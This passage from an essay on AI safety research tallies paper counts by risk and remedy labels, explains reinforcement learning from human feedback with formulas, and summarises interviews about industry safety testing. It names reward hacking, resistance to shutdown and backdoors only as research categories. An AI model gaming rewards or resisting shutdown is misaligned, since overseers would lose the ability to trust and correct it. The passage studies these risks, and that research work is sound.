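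The same two researchers later built a much larger collection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025 by adding work from 35 laboratories and other sources, MIRI among them. One of the two then gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it addressed and up to three for its remedies, working from titles and abstracts. These are some of the counts:

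| Label | Type | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Remedy | 217 |
| Misidentified or misspecified goals and rewards | Risk | 145 |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | Risk | 140 |
| Adversarial training | Remedy | 131 |
| Perturbation-based attacks | Risk | 130 |
| Reward hacking and specification gaming | Risk | 97 |
| Normative work on value alignment and corrigibility | Remedy | 81 |
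| Training on human or AI feedback | Remedy | 78 |
| Resistance to shutdown | Risk | 34 |
| Formal theory of corrigibility | Remedy | 32 |
| Backdoors | Risk | 22 |

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the most common remedy, followed by the science of evaluations, with 203 papers, and benchmark datasets and test environments, with 177. Measurement has therefore become one of the field's largest subjects.

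Whether reward hacking lagged behind robustness depends on how one categorizes the papers. Reward hacking has 97 papers and perturbation attacks have 130. But reward hacking usually starts with a reward that fails to capture what the designer wanted, and another 145 papers have the label for misspecified goals and rewards. With both labels counted, the topic looks at least as large as perturbation attacks, although some papers may have both. Corrigibility looks small even when grouped with value alignment. Together they have 81 papers, many of which may barely discuss shutting a system down.

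The labels under robustness total 944, twice the 471 for learning rewards and values. The robustness heading is very broad, though, and includes 124 labels for methods that help agents learn from less data. Nobody checked any of the labels independently. The collection started from the earlier review, so it inherits some of that review's bias toward the word "robust". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also added the NeurIPS ML Safety workshop from 2022 to 2024 as a source, so some work on the workshop's topics is counted because the workshop accepted it.

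Overall, robustness seems to have outgrown corrigibility, and the gap opened early. The data from Juric and colleagues stops in 2019, the year of the first SafeAI and the first ICML workshop on uncertainty, and RobustBench came a year later. The workshops and RobustBench can't have caused growth that was already under way. Older tests are harder to rule out as a cause, because researchers had been measuring errors within a fixed perturbation limit since 2014, and the OOD baseline dates from 2016. If a benchmark did draw researchers to robustness, it was probably an older one that the workshops took up.

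### How human feedback reached chatbots

Two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and Paul Christiano, also worked on the 2017 paper about human preferences. That paper addresses the agenda's problem of scalable oversight, since it deals with goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula.

The method replaces the formula with people's choices. A person sees two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip $A$ a score $r(A)$ that predicts those choices:

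$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

If the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the person's actual choices, which here is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B. The agent then learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues tried this on Atari games and simulated robots, and needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

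For language models, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer, and developers usually train a model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model may drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

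Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was in commercial use before the ML Safety workshop existed. Rifaki's *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List*, last updated in April 2026, shows how the work developed. After the 2017 paper came one on summarising text, at NeurIPS 2020, and one from Anthropic in 2021 on a general assistant. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then used human feedback to make language models follow instructions. NeurIPS published their paper in 2022, but OpenAI had already made the resulting InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers that January. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out shortly before the workshop met in December.

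The main papers on the list appeared in the conferences' main programmes or came directly from companies. Benchmarks from outside the workshops played a part. The 2017 team used Atari games, a standard test in reinforcement learning, partly to check whether an agent that learned from human choices could match one that saw the game's score. Ouyang and colleagues reported some public tests of truthfulness and toxicity, but their main evidence was human preference. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

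This success is in tension with the advice in *Devising ML Metrics* to avoid human judges. The problem that human feedback addressed was poorly defined, and paying people to judge answers was a practical way around that. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; in its seventh version by February 2026), Lambert calls preference data "the engine" of the method and explains that developers use people's recorded choices as a proxy because they can't write down precisely what people want from a model.

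Human feedback came with its own form of measurement, because a proxy that can train a model can also score one. Christiano and colleagues turned a vague goal into a number that engineers could then improve. The case suggests that a safety method can spread without a fixed public dataset, but not that it can spread without measurement. Human feedback also had a commercial advantage that OOD detectors lacked, because customers notice immediately when a chatbot follows instructions better, and that alone might have been enough to spread it.

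### What developers test before release

Published benchmarks may matter less than their prominence suggests when companies that train chatbots decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time, between November 2025 and January 2026. The industry participants said that their own safety evaluations informed important decisions but did not use published benchmarks. They relied on internal tests, attempts by colleagues to make the model misbehave, records of real use and complaints from users.

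They also knew little about what happened to their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether any other developer had adopted it. Another thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, because a bad score has no clear consequences.

Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what is unsafe, a problem that image benchmarks with labels such as "cat" mostly avoid. A participant who built a mental-health benchmark said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field, and that getting them to agree well enough took repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Some participants saw such disagreement as a fault to fix, while others thought it reflected real differences in what people consider safe, which would make a single correct label misleading.

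Li and colleagues recruited five participants through professional contacts and social media, and none described working on adversarial images or OOD detection. Five interviews can't show what the industry as a whole does, but they suggest that a benchmark's developer may be unable to say whether anybody uses it, which makes it even harder for outsiders to trace a benchmark into a product.

Developers' reports on their models give another partial view. Some include published benchmarks, and Google DeepMind used BBQ scores as a safety measure for its Gemma models, but a published score doesn't show whether it affected the decision to release a model. Some developers also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, and use them to judge how much protection a model needs. Workshop benchmarks have a different purpose. Researchers use AUROC, for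 example, to rank detectors, so a higher score is better, whereas a higher score on a dangerous capability is a cause for concern.
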